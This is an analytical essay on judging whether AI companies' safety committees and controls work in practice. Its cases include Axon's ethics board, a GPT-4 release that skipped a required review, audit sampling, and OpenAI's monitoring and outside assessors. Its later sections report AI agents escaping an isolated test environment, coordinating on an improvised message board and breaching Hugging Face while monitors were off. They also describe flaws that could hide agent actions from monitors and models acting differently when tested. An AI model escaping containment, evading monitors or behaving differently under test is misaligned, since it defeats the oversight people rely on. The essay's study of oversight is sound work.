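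Better technology can justify a different decision, and the board had said it would reconsider face recognition once it was far more accurate and worked equally well for different groups. Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle can still reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people, which suggests that it had not met the second condition. The board could not hold Axon to either condition because most of its members had resigned by then. Barry Friedman, the Policing Project's director and a former chair of the board, had to ask Axon through a journalist to publish its evaluations.

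### Axon ignores advice in 2022

In spring 2022 the board considered a small trial of a drone carrying a Taser. Police would have used it only where it might keep an officer from firing a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial. (Twelve votes imply a slightly larger board than the eleven members Schuett and colleagues count.) Because Axon could go ahead anyway, the board also insisted on the controls a responsible trial would need, and it was starting work on a public report.

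On 2 June, less than ten days after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and link them to live camera surveillance. The board had warned against such surveillance for years, and members had pleaded with Axon before the announcement to hold back. On 6 June nine of them resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them.

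Axon then halted the project, as Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reports. The resignations appear to have stopped the project after the vote failed to, although the timing cannot rule out other reasons. But members can apply this pressure only once. Axon's next advisory body, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, gives feedback on a limited number of products. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that the company later bought a maker of military drones.

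### Google's council fails over its membership

Google named eight members to its council in 2019 and planned four meetings a year, twice as many as Axon's board held. It also planned to publish a summary of the discussions. Two of the appointees were controversial, and employees petitioned Google to remove them. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, announced on Twitter that he was resigning in protest at how Google had set up the council.

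Google closed the council before it had a record of giving advice, so nobody can say whether the company would have listened to it. Schuett and colleagues cite the case to warn that a poor choice of first members can threaten a whole board. A separate appointments committee with time to consult employees might have spotted the problem. The employees who signed the petitions had no formal role, but they probably had more influence on the council's future than its members did.

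### Microsoft reportedly skips a required review

Microsoft and OpenAI had a stronger arrangement on paper. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviews advanced models before their first release. The two companies had agreed on capability levels that trigger a review, and Microsoft wrote that they had used the process on several models, including GPT-4.

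In April 2026 *The New Yorker* reported that Microsoft had made GPT-4 available to users without going through this board. According to Madhyamam's summary of the article, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft tested the model in India in 2022 through its search engine, Bing, although OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, McCauley, an OpenAI director, found out when an employee asked her as she was leaving a meeting whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it.

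Both accounts depend on the same magazine investigation, so they count as one source, though the magazine drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. If the investigation is right, the companies required a review but had nothing that prevented a release without one. Microsoft's 2023 statement could still be accurate, because the joint board may have reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test and before the general release, but a reader who had only that statement would have concluded that the process worked.

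OpenAI's directors had more formal power than the joint board because they could dismiss the chief executive, as they did in November 2023. But they depended on him for information. In testimony that jurors heard in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, McCauley said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Piedmont Exedra also reported that Musk's lawyer alleged Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one.

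### Whether only a veto matters

Critics of advisory committees argue that a company will follow advice that requires little sacrifice and ignore advice that requires a lot, so the committee makes no difference when it matters. Axon's two decisions fit that description well. In 2019 it gave up a product it was not building, and in 2022 it overrode its advisers on one that its chief executive wanted. Schuett and colleagues also expect boards with binding powers to be more effective.

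But Axon's board did more than endorse what the company already planned. The resigning members said in their statement that the board's influence had led Axon to withdraw a new software tool that collected data from social media websites. That was a larger concession than the one on face recognition, because the tool already existed. The members had an interest in showing that their years on the board had been worthwhile, but they were denouncing Axon at the time and had little reason to flatter it.

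The Indian test is evidence that a strong rule is not enough. A veto works only if the company has to wait for the committee's approval. Otherwise, the people the review is supposed to restrain can choose to ignore it. The chatbot company would have to build the committee's approval into its publishing software, as with the doctor's signature, and prevent any manager from switching the check off alone.

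Advice is therefore valuable while a company is undecided, especially if the advisers are involved early and can publish, but it has much less influence on a chief executive who has made up his mind. Since the most dangerous launches may also be among the most profitable, the lack of a veto is a serious weakness in a safety committee, even one with a good record on smaller matters.

Some bodies can elect members of a company's board, which is different from giving advice or holding a veto. One example is the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Over several years this power could matter more than a veto, because directors choose the chief executive and oversee everything else, but it may have little effect on a particular decision next week. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new safety policy and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development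 if its safeguards were inadequate. The trustees' power to elect directors doesn't establish whether they saw the new policy in advance or had to consent to it. To find out who approved it, a reader would need the old policy's rule on amendments, which governed the change, and a dated record of the approval. The same two documents would show who approved a change at any company that rewrites its own safety rules.

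### Whether outsiders are too slow or know too little

Companies can reasonably object to giving outsiders more power. Outside advisers may not understand the product well enough to judge it, and they may meet twice a year while engineers release software every week. Although it depends on management, a committee of employees would be faster and better informed.

Axon's board began with some of these problems. Its first meetings were mostly presentations by Axon staff, which left little time for discussion, and it once learned about a product shortly before the meeting to discuss it. The Axon AI Ethics Board described several remedies. Axon started sending briefings in advance, often as short videos, and arranged meetings around its development schedule. Members sent written questions to engineers and got detailed answers. A subcommittee on face recognition held regular calls between meetings.

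Schuett and colleagues also suggest that a permanent subcommittee could review releases, so that a launch would not have to wait for the full board. Some members could attend project team meetings, and the board could hire a specialist firm for questions beyond its expertise. Full-time members would learn the most, but suitable people are scarce and usually have other jobs. Outside committees already monitor clinical trials while the trials are running, so independent reviewers do not have to wait until a project is finished.

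These remedies cost money and take up engineers' time, and even then a committee of outsiders could not review every weekly update, nor would it need to. The chatbot company could let routine changes through and send the committee only new medical features and versions that do worse on safety tests. For the reason given earlier, someone other than the product team would have to decide which changes the committee reviews.

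Slowness does not explain what happened at Axon in 2022 either. The advisers had already studied the narrower drone proposal and voted on it. Friedman told Fronteras Desk that the drones were a couple of years away even on Axon's best timeline, and asked why the company had needed to jump ahead. Giving the board a few more weeks would have made little difference to that schedule. A company that says its advisers are too slow should be able to name a decision they delayed and say how long the delay was.

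### A veto that nobody has used

Suppose the chatbot company gives its committee a veto, and after two years the committee has never used it. Perhaps every version was safe, or the engineers fixed the problems first because they knew the committee would object. The members may also have been too timid or too poorly informed to refuse anything. The unused veto is consistent with all of these explanations, so it proves neither that the chatbot was safe nor that the committee is a sham. The question also arises at OpenAI, whose Safety and Security Committee has had the authority to delay releases since 2024.

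The number of launches a committee has approved in a row helps a little in judging whether it is careless. Suppose a careful committee would refuse one launch in ten on average, and a careless one would refuse none. The careful committee has about a 35% chance of approving ten launches in a row (0.9^10), so ten approvals are only weak evidence of carelessness. Its chance of approving thirty in a row is about 4%, so suspicion is more reasonable by then. But this calculation assumes that the engineers keep submitting unsafe versions at the same rate. If they learn what the committee will refuse and stop submitting it, a careful committee could also approve thirty in a row.

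Better evidence comes from the committee's records of what happened before each vote. The committee might have sent a version back for more tests, attached a condition, or delayed a launch by two weeks, or a team might have withdrawn a proposal after a difficult meeting. If the company publishes the number of approvals, conditions, delays and withdrawals each year, outsiders can tell an active committee from an idle one without learning any product secrets. If the committee wrote down in advance which results would make it refuse, an assessor can compare the results the committee saw with that standard and look for a launch it should have stopped.

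Last, an assessor with access to the committee's agenda and the company's list of releases can compare them to find releases that never reached the committee. A committee's voting record can look perfect even if the company launches its riskiest products without asking the committee. The Indian test, as *The New Yorker* described it, would not have appeared in the joint board's records as an approval or a refusal, because Microsoft never completed the review.

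## Testing whether an adopted change works in practice

A committee that sees every launch and can stop any of them may still approve a safeguard that fails in use, so checking whether a safeguard works requires evidence about the safeguard itself.

### Sound design and steady operation

Auditors call a specific safeguard, such as a required approval or a monitoring system, a *control*. They assess separately whether it would prevent the problem if staff used it as intended and whether it operated throughout the period under review. In security audits of technology suppliers, a Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, usually several months.

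Suppose the chatbot company's publishing software now blocks any version that a doctor hasn't signed. On 1 June an auditor reads the code, tries to publish an unsigned version and finds that the software blocks it. This shows that the block worked on 1 June, but engineers might switch it off in July to fix an urgent fault and forget to switch it back on until September. To show that the block operated from June to December, the company needs records from the whole period, such as a list of every change to the setting.

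A control can also be badly designed even if it operates every day. For example, the doctor might sign every version but have only one afternoon to test each one.

US prosecutors draw a similar distinction when they assess a company's efforts to prevent wrongdoing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives them three questions. Is the programme well designed? Is the company applying it earnestly and in good faith, with enough resources and power for it to function? Does it work in practice? The question about resources is useful for safety reviews because a lack of resources often explains why a good design fails. The doctor with one afternoon is an example, and a reader could spot that problem from a staffing list before anyone gets hurt. The guidance sets no pass mark because prosecutors judge each company individually.

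### Policies, staff and logs

Evidence about a control runs from weak to strong. The table applies each kind to the doctor's signature.

| Evidence | At the chatbot company | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | The handbook requires a signature | Nobody follows it |
| Staff statement | The head of testing says every version gets one | She may not know about the hospital version |
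| Log | The publishing software lists each version and its signature | Some releases may bypass the software |
| Sampled records | An auditor picks releases at random and reads the doctor's notes | Failures may be rare, or missing from the list |
| Live or replayed test | An auditor tries to publish an unsigned version | The block may be off next week |
| Measured outcome | Fewer users get dangerous advice | Something else may have caused the fall |

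A policy's text sometimes doesn't settle what the company has to do. In February 2026, safety experts said that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards required by its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for testing models and deciding which protections they need. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), OpenAI replied that the extra protections applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with an ability to work alone for long periods, and that this model had not shown that ability. Outsiders could not settle the dispute by reading the framework, because the answer depended partly on test results that only OpenAI had.

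Staff know more than the handbook covers, but what they say can be too general to test a control. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned in autumn 2026. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and called for a change of culture. He was well placed to judge and gave up his job to speak, but his statement doesn't show whether a particular monitor was running on a particular day. An employee's account helps most when it names a date and a system, because someone can then look for the record.

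Companies can find failures in their logs that nobody noticed at the time. In summer 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which its models had reached real systems. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that two of the affected organisations Anthropic managed to contact hadn't detected the activity, so waiting for complaints would have missed them. The commentary recommends keeping a "receipt" for every test with the version, configuration and approver, so that if a fault is found months later, the company can tell which results it affected.

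A log is more convincing if the people whose work it records cannot edit it. Even then, it may record only that an action took place. For example, the publishing software would log the doctor's signature even if she had signed without reading anything.

### What 59 random records can show

To find out whether the doctor did the work, an auditor has to read her notes. There may be too many to read them all, so the auditor can read a random sample. If the doctor's check is missing or inadequate in 5% of releases, the chance that 59 random releases are all fine is 0.95^59, or just under 0.05. A sample of 59 therefore gives the auditor just over a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, while a sample of 58 gives slightly less than 95%.

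If all 59 records pass, the auditor can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 5%, but it may not be zero. A control that fails 1% of the time has about a 55% chance of passing all 59 checks. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure at that rate, the auditor needs to check 299 records.

Random sampling will probably miss very rare failures. If Anthropic had checked 59 of its 141,000 runs at random, its chance of finding at least one of the three serious cases would have been about 1 in 800. For a 95% chance, it would have had to check about 89,000. When a single failure could be a disaster, it makes more sense to have software search every record and people examine what it flags.

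The calculation also holds only if the auditor chooses at random from a complete list. Suppose the chatbot company made 1,000 releases to its customers last year and skipped the doctor for 50 of them. If its managers choose the 59 records and take them all from the other 950, the auditor's chance of finding a failure drops from 95% to zero. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since a manager who wants to be helpful may send the releases with the tidiest paperwork. The auditor should ask for the whole list, compare it with a separate source such as the customers' own update histories, and then use a random number generator to choose the records.

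It is a bigger problem if the control doesn't cover the most dangerous cases. Suppose a monitoring system watches 95% of a company's AI activity without ever failing, and the other 5% consists of tests in which engineers encourage models to hack. An auditor who sampled only the monitored activity would find no failures and would miss the gap. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the company wants, were not active in those tests.

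It is safer to list every place where the control should apply, check the most dangerous places in full, and sample the rest. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to cover all internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The monitoring also covers every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and "most workloads" for somewhat weaker models. The next question is which workloads are left out, and whether any of them involve hacking.

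OpenAI also uses random sampling inside the system. Quick automated filters check activity first and pass anything suspicious to more thorough reviewers. OpenAI is still evaluating whether the filters recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also passes on a random 5% of what they don't flag. If one kind of misbehaviour got past the filters 59 times, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one instance reached a reviewer, by the same arithmetic as before. The sampling is therefore good protection against repeated problems, but misbehaviour that happens only once and gets past the filters has a 95% chance of not being reviewed.

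### Replaying the July incident

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published the results of a test in which it replayed the recorded activity from July with the new monitoring system switched on. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the original incident. OpenAI said this would have given its responders time to step in.

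The replay is real evidence because the system could have failed it. If the alert had come after the breach, or not at all, the test would have shown that the new monitoring could not catch even a known attack in time. The test also produced a number that OpenAI can compare with results from later versions.

But OpenAI built and adjusted the system after studying the incident, so passing this test is weaker evidence that it would catch a new one. The company also ran the test itself, and Diario TI notes that it had published no independent validation. A system that raised the alarm constantly would also pass, so a reader needs to know how many false alarms it produces in an ordinary week. And the replay contains only what the agents did in July, so it can't show what the others might have tried if a responder had stopped some of them.

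An alert also has to lead to action, so the 30 hours would have helped only if somebody had used them. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, reported that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, weeks before the breach. OpenAI later conceded that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

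In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going, according to Business Today. This is better evidence than the replay, because nobody had prepared the incident and a human responded. But it is a single success that OpenAI chose and reported itself. If the monitors missed another escape that month, OpenAI may not know. The checklist should also list the failed isolation separately from the successful monitoring.

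The replay would be stronger if OpenAI stopped adjusting the system, wrote down what would count as a pass, and then tested it on incidents its builders had never seen. OpenAI's researchers have done something similar elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a method that estimates how often a new model will misbehave by having it answer real conversations from an earlier model's users. The GPT-5.4 result deserves the most weight because the researchers fixed their estimates before they could see how the model behaved after release, and so could not adjust them to fit. For three older models, they made the comparison when the results were already known. Where the rate of a problem changed significantly between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for standard tests.

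Outsiders can also look for weaknesses that the builders did not think of. Two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. They found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. They examined the system as it stood up to 21 July, so their findings don't contradict the October replay of the expanded version. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The fixes would get a 3 on the checklist until someone repeats the test.

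### Measuring the harm

For most controls, the best evidence is that the harm became less common. The chatbot company could count dangerous answers per 10,000 medical conversations before and after it introduced the doctor's check. It would have to count them the same way both times. If it also hired people to look for bad answers when it introduced the check, they could find more of them even if the chatbot had improved.

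Serious incidents are often too rare for a count to show whether a change worked. Suppose a company has averaged two a year. If nothing improves, it still has about a 37% chance of going the next six months without one, so a company that announces six months without an incident may only have been lucky. The chance of going eighteen months without one is about 5%.

Companies therefore rely on substitutes, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a weakness in each. A fixed set of tests covers known problems, but a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Monitoring real use avoids this, but monitors miss some problems, and safeguards that block bad actions also hide what the model would have done without them. Automated auditors can search for rare failures by repeatedly changing the situation, but a failure they provoke may hardly ever occur in normal use.

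Test scores can still be useful for comparing models, even when they don't accurately predict how often a model will misbehave. In one OpenAI study, models that reasoned a lot about how they were being graded obeyed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. But models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use.

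### Four assessors inside OpenAI

Most of this evidence is inside the company. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would send staff to examine some of it as embedded assessors. The terms below come from thezvi's quotations of that announcement and from the assessors' own statements.

| Assessor | Question | Access | Publication |
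|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to undermine human control, and would safeguards notice? | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Saved versions of the model, records of the run and its monitoring | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
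| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception? | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR and OpenAI also plan a broader test of the monitoring, but they haven't agreed on its scope. They could use it to repeat the summer's tests and see whether the fixes work.

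An assessor often learns where to look by talking to staff, but OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in August. To publish this, Apollo would have to find evidence of it in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so publicly and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

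OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so because the information is unfavourable. Apollo may not always be able to tell why something was withheld. Its main protection is the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". METR and Redwood lacked part of that right in the summer. OpenAI received their full 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, but METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

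Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which also receives the full, unredacted findings.

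Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, since an unreleased research model carried out most of the July breach. If Transluce found a problem with such a model, the committee would know about it but the public would not.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings are published. This is sensible for security weaknesses, but the eventual report should describe what the assessors originally found and when. Otherwise, readers will see only the repaired version and conclude that the control had worked all along.

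### Whether the access matches the pledge

Critics compared these terms with Sam Altman's September pledge of "employee-like access". Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR had proposed in October that assessors should ideally have access to code and infrastructure similar to that of an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's actual assignment is "less expansive" than that proposal.

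Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements confirm most of the restrictions the article lists. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He may well have a grievance, but he had also been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the July incident, so he knew what such work requires.

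thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For anyone checking a promised review, this matters more than the length of the pilots. The assessors may learn a great deal about how OpenAI's models behave and still leave open whether the company carried out what its committee recommended.

OpenAI describes the arrangement differently. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors get "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". The company also told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that assessors have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Transluce and OpenAI plan to run a fuller assessment in early 2027. The access may well be deeper than most outside evaluators have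 had, but it falls short of what Altman promised.

None of the four appears to have published findings by early December 2026, when Transluce was only due to start. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at the safety group Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. If that happens, the relevant control should stay at its current grade on the checklist, because an assessor cannot pass a control it was unable to test.

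### Whether the committee caused the change

A change can be real and effective even if the committee did not cause it. The company may have been planning it already, or may have acted because of an accident, a regulator or a competitor. The timing of the change, records of disagreement and what the company gave up to make it can help to identify the cause.

If a change began before the committee recommended it, the committee didn't cause it, and a good baseline will show this. A change that came afterwards is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, attributes the company's stronger safeguards to the July incident and to early evidence that its Astra model might reach a critical level of hacking ability. The committee may have influenced the details, but the timing alone gives no reason to think so.

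The more specific a change is, the easier it is to trace. METR and Redwood can't take credit for the overall expansion of OpenAI's monitoring, because it was already under way while they were testing the system. But they can reasonably claim credit for the fixes to vulnerabilities that OpenAI learned about only from their reports.

Records of disagreement are often the best evidence that a committee changed a decision. Suppose the chatbot company's managers propose delaying a launch by two weeks, the committee insists on four, and the company waits four. The committee can be credited with the extra two weeks. If the managers had proposed four weeks themselves, the committee's vote would have changed nothing, even though the announcement would read the same. Companies rarely publish such records, but an assessor could read the proposals and minutes and report how often the final decision differed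 from what management first proposed.

How much a company disrupts its own work for safety helps to show whether it is serious. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks over the summer and kept its largest planned training run on hold. After the September escape, it stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days. A company that wanted only to look careful could have chosen something less disruptive. But the pauses don't show who asked for them, and OpenAI had a reason to stress the disruption. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause when it argued that all developers should follow common standards.

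A change often has several causes. Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Altman promised to match it while OpenAI was still dealing with the July incident. OpenAI then signed the White House accord, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the accord. Anthropic's pledge, the July incident and the accord all came before the November announcement, and no outsider can say how much each contributed.

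Comparing companies can help when internal records are unavailable. If a competitor without a safety committee made the same change in the same month, the committee probably made little difference.

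## OpenAI's ninety-day review of 2024, followed to the end of 2026

OpenAI's review is a good case for trying out these checks because the company published both its promise and its update, and more than two years have passed since. In that time, OpenAI has also changed its legal structure and had a serious security incident, so it is hard to tell which changes the review caused.

### The promise and the people on the committee

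OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024. When announcing the committee, OpenAI also said it had recently begun training its next frontier model (frontier models are the most capable AI models of the day). The committee's standing job was to advise the full board on critical safety and security decisions, and the ninety-day review was a first task.

Bret Taylor chaired the committee, and the other three directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. The five employees were the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Paul Nakasone joined in June. OpenAI also said it would consult outside experts, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin, though Joyce was already advising OpenAI on security.

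These people knew OpenAI's safeguards well, but several of them were reviewing their own work. The head of security, for example, helped judge the company's security. Altman helped write the recommendations, sat on the board that would vote on them, and ran the company that would have to carry them out.

The committee's report to the board was due by 26 August, the ninetieth day. OpenAI published its update on 16 September, day 111, which its promise allowed because the deadline applied only to the committee's report. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI confirmed that the board had received the recommendations but didn't say when, so a reader can't tell whether the committee met the deadline.

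### Grading the five areas

OpenAI wrote that it was sharing the committee's recommendations "across five key areas, which we are adopting". This could mean that the board adopted everything, or that OpenAI listed only what the board adopted. The company didn't number the recommendations or mention any rejections, so outsiders can't calculate what fraction it accepted.

The table splits the five areas into twelve statements and grades each as it stood on the day of the update. The number shows progress, from 0 (rejected) to 5 (effective). The letter shows whether the measure is strong, intermediate or weak, and R marks something OpenAI was already doing.

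| Area | Statement | Kind | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The SSC becomes an independent board committee under Zico Kolter | Completed act | 3I |
| Governance | The SSC hears about major releases and, with the full board, can delay them | Begun, with a review of the o1 model | 3I |
| Security | Divide up internal information more strictly | Under way | 1S |
| Security | Add staff to the round-the-clock security teams | Under way | 1I |
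| Security | Consider a centre for AI companies to share threat information | Intent | 1W |
| Transparency | Look for more ways to explain safety work | Intent | 1W |
| Transparency | Publish test reports with new models | Existing practice | R |
| Outside collaboration | Explore more independent testing | Intent, with some work under way | 1I |
| Outside collaboration | Work with the US and UK AI safety institutes | Agreements reached | 3I |
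| Outside collaboration | Study laboratory uses of AI with Los Alamos National Laboratory | Existing practice | R |
| Unified framework | Create one safety framework with clear criteria for launches, which the SSC must approve | Intent | 1I |
| Unified framework | Reorganise the research, safety and policy teams | Completed act, few details | 3W |

None of the twelve statements has a completion date, so none could score a 2. Assigning the letters involves some judgement. The committee ranks as intermediate because it works like a second person independently checking a dose. It would rank as strong if OpenAI's systems blocked the release of any model the committee had not approved.

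The clearest result was the change in governance. Altman, Taylor and all five employees were off the committee, so it no longer consisted largely of people checking their own work. But its four members, Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, were still all OpenAI directors, and the last three had taken part in the ninety-day review.

OpenAI also reported that the committee had reviewed the safety criteria and test results for o1, a new model. That shows the committee had started work, but OpenAI didn't say whether its review changed anything about the launch.

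### What the restructuring agreements added

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware permitted the change after securing twenty commitments, known as the restructuring agreements. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Rob Bonta said his office had investigated for a year and a half and won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

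Not For Private Gain (2026) has gone through the agreements paragraph by paragraph. Staff of two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wrote its report, and they regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public. They nevertheless give OpenAI credit for several commitments it has kept. By their account, the agreements changed the SSC's position in these ways:

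- It is a committee of the nonprofit's board, so its only duty is to OpenAI's mission and not to the corporation's shareholders.
- It oversees how the corporation develops models as well as how it releases them.
- It has a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security.
- It can require the corporation to reduce a risk, and can halt a release.
- Its chair may not be a director of the corporation but can observe the corporation's board meetings.

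The corporation's own directors must also consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security.

The right to approve could be much stronger than the 2024 authority to delay. But OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so readers can't tell whether a risky internal test needs the committee's approval, or what happens if the committee doesn't reply.

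The committee is also less independent of the corporation than the list suggests. In its September 2026 report, Not For Private Gain counted Kolter as the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board and not the corporation's. The other directors who could overrule management on behalf of the mission also ran the business. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, each run a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

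The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to name a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. In September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined that board and the SSC. According to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he is only a non-voting observer on the corporation's board. His appointment therefore appears to meet the requirement.

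A company that wanted only reassurance would be unlikely to choose Christiano. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his appointment is only a change of membership until someone can identify a decision it changed.

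The committee may also be short of staff. All its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to support its oversight, although it has hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The corporation must supply the nonprofit with staff and resources, but the contract for this is private too. The committee may well rely on OpenAI employees who report to the managers it oversees.

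### Two requests for a delay

Kolter testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed models on many other occasions. He reported no pushback when the committee used its authority.

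Kolter's court testimony is the best public evidence that the committee's power to delay is more than a claim in OpenAI's announcements. He gave a number that OpenAI's lawyers and Musk's could both have checked against internal records. He had an obvious interest in making his committee look active, but inventing two formal requests would have been a foolish risk.

The delays caused by questions may be more informative than the formal requests. If a model's release slipped because the committee was waiting for data, OpenAI was treating the committee's review as a requirement for launch, which is how an approval is supposed to work. In the reported Indian test of GPT-4 in 2022, by contrast, Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's review.

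The delays are hard to judge from Kolter's quoted testimony, which doesn't identify the models, the dates, the length of each delay or the committee's concerns. The requests could have come before or after the restructuring agreements gave the committee more power. Management may not have pushed back because it wanted more time anyway, or because the committee asked only for delays that management could easily accept.

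The total number of reviews is missing as well. Two formal requests in five launches would suggest a demanding committee, while two in fifty would be much weaker evidence of one. OpenAI could fill most of these gaps without revealing secrets by publishing, for each request, the release date management had proposed, the actual release date, and a general reason such as "more testing of biological risks".

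### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a harder test of the committee than an ordinary launch because the danger arose during internal testing, when there was no product release to prompt a review.

Not For Private Gain has reconstructed the events from OpenAI's technical report and press coverage. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them joined the attack.

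| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents exchanged messages on an improvised board | A team noticed in May, but nobody understood the significance |
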